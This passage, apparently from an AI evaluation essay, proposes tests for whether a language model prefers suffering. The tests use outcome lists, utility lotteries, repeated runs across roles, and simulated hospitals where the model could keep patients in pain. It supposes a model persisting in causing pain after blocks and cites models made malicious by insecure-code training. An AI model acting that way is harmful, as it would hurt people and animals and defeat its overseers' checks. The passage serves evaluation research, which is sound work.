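The wellbeing curves come closest, but the good they offer is more wellbeing, and a model might care less about a person's happiness than about their agony, or respond to the two differently. In the 20 examples that Mazeika and colleagues print from their main list, no two outcomes differ only in how much someone suffers. If a model ranked the asteroid impact above a fall in poverty, that would be a reason to investigate, but the model might prefer an empty world, like an agent that likes E and is indifferent to S.

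### A test for an abhorrent goal

A better list would describe the same world several times and change only the number of people in severe pain, from none to a million. Each description would make explicit that the pain has no benefits and that nobody deserves it. A model that chose the larger number in every comparison, whichever option came first and across several wordings, would have expressed a preference for suffering. It would also help to include animals, and to let the model decline to choose so that a habit of answering "A" isn't mistaken for a preference.

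Lotteries could then show how strong the preference was. Suppose the world as it is has a utility of 0 and a 10% fall in global poverty has a utility of 1. If the model would give up the fall in poverty for a 0.1% chance of mass suffering and a 99.9% chance of no change, then mass suffering has a utility of at least 1,000. Given what Ford and colleagues found, we should measure the strength of the preference in more than one way and trust the result only if the measurements roughly agree.

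The answers would still be only what the model says, and it might be playing a character. We would need to repeat the test with no assigned role, with several ordinary roles, and on different days. A preference for suffering that appeared in one run out of twenty would be worth reporting separately, rather than averaging it with the other runs, because a user sees only one run.

The strongest evidence would come from what the model does when it has to give something up to cause suffering. Zhou and Ackerman's competition could offer more suffering as the prize, described in a way that didn't resemble the causes developers train models to refuse. A better test would put the model in control of a simulated hospital or barn, where it could keep the patients or animals in pain only by sacrificing part of its assigned task. If it made that sacrifice repeatedly, found new ways to cause pain when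 we blocked the old ones, and turned down equally easy painless methods, an abhorrent goal would be a much better explanation than a bias in its answers.

Before relying on such a test, we should try it on models we already have reason to suspect, such as those that became malicious after training on insecure code. If the test couldn't distinguish them from ordinary models, finding no preference for suffering in an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that the model has none.
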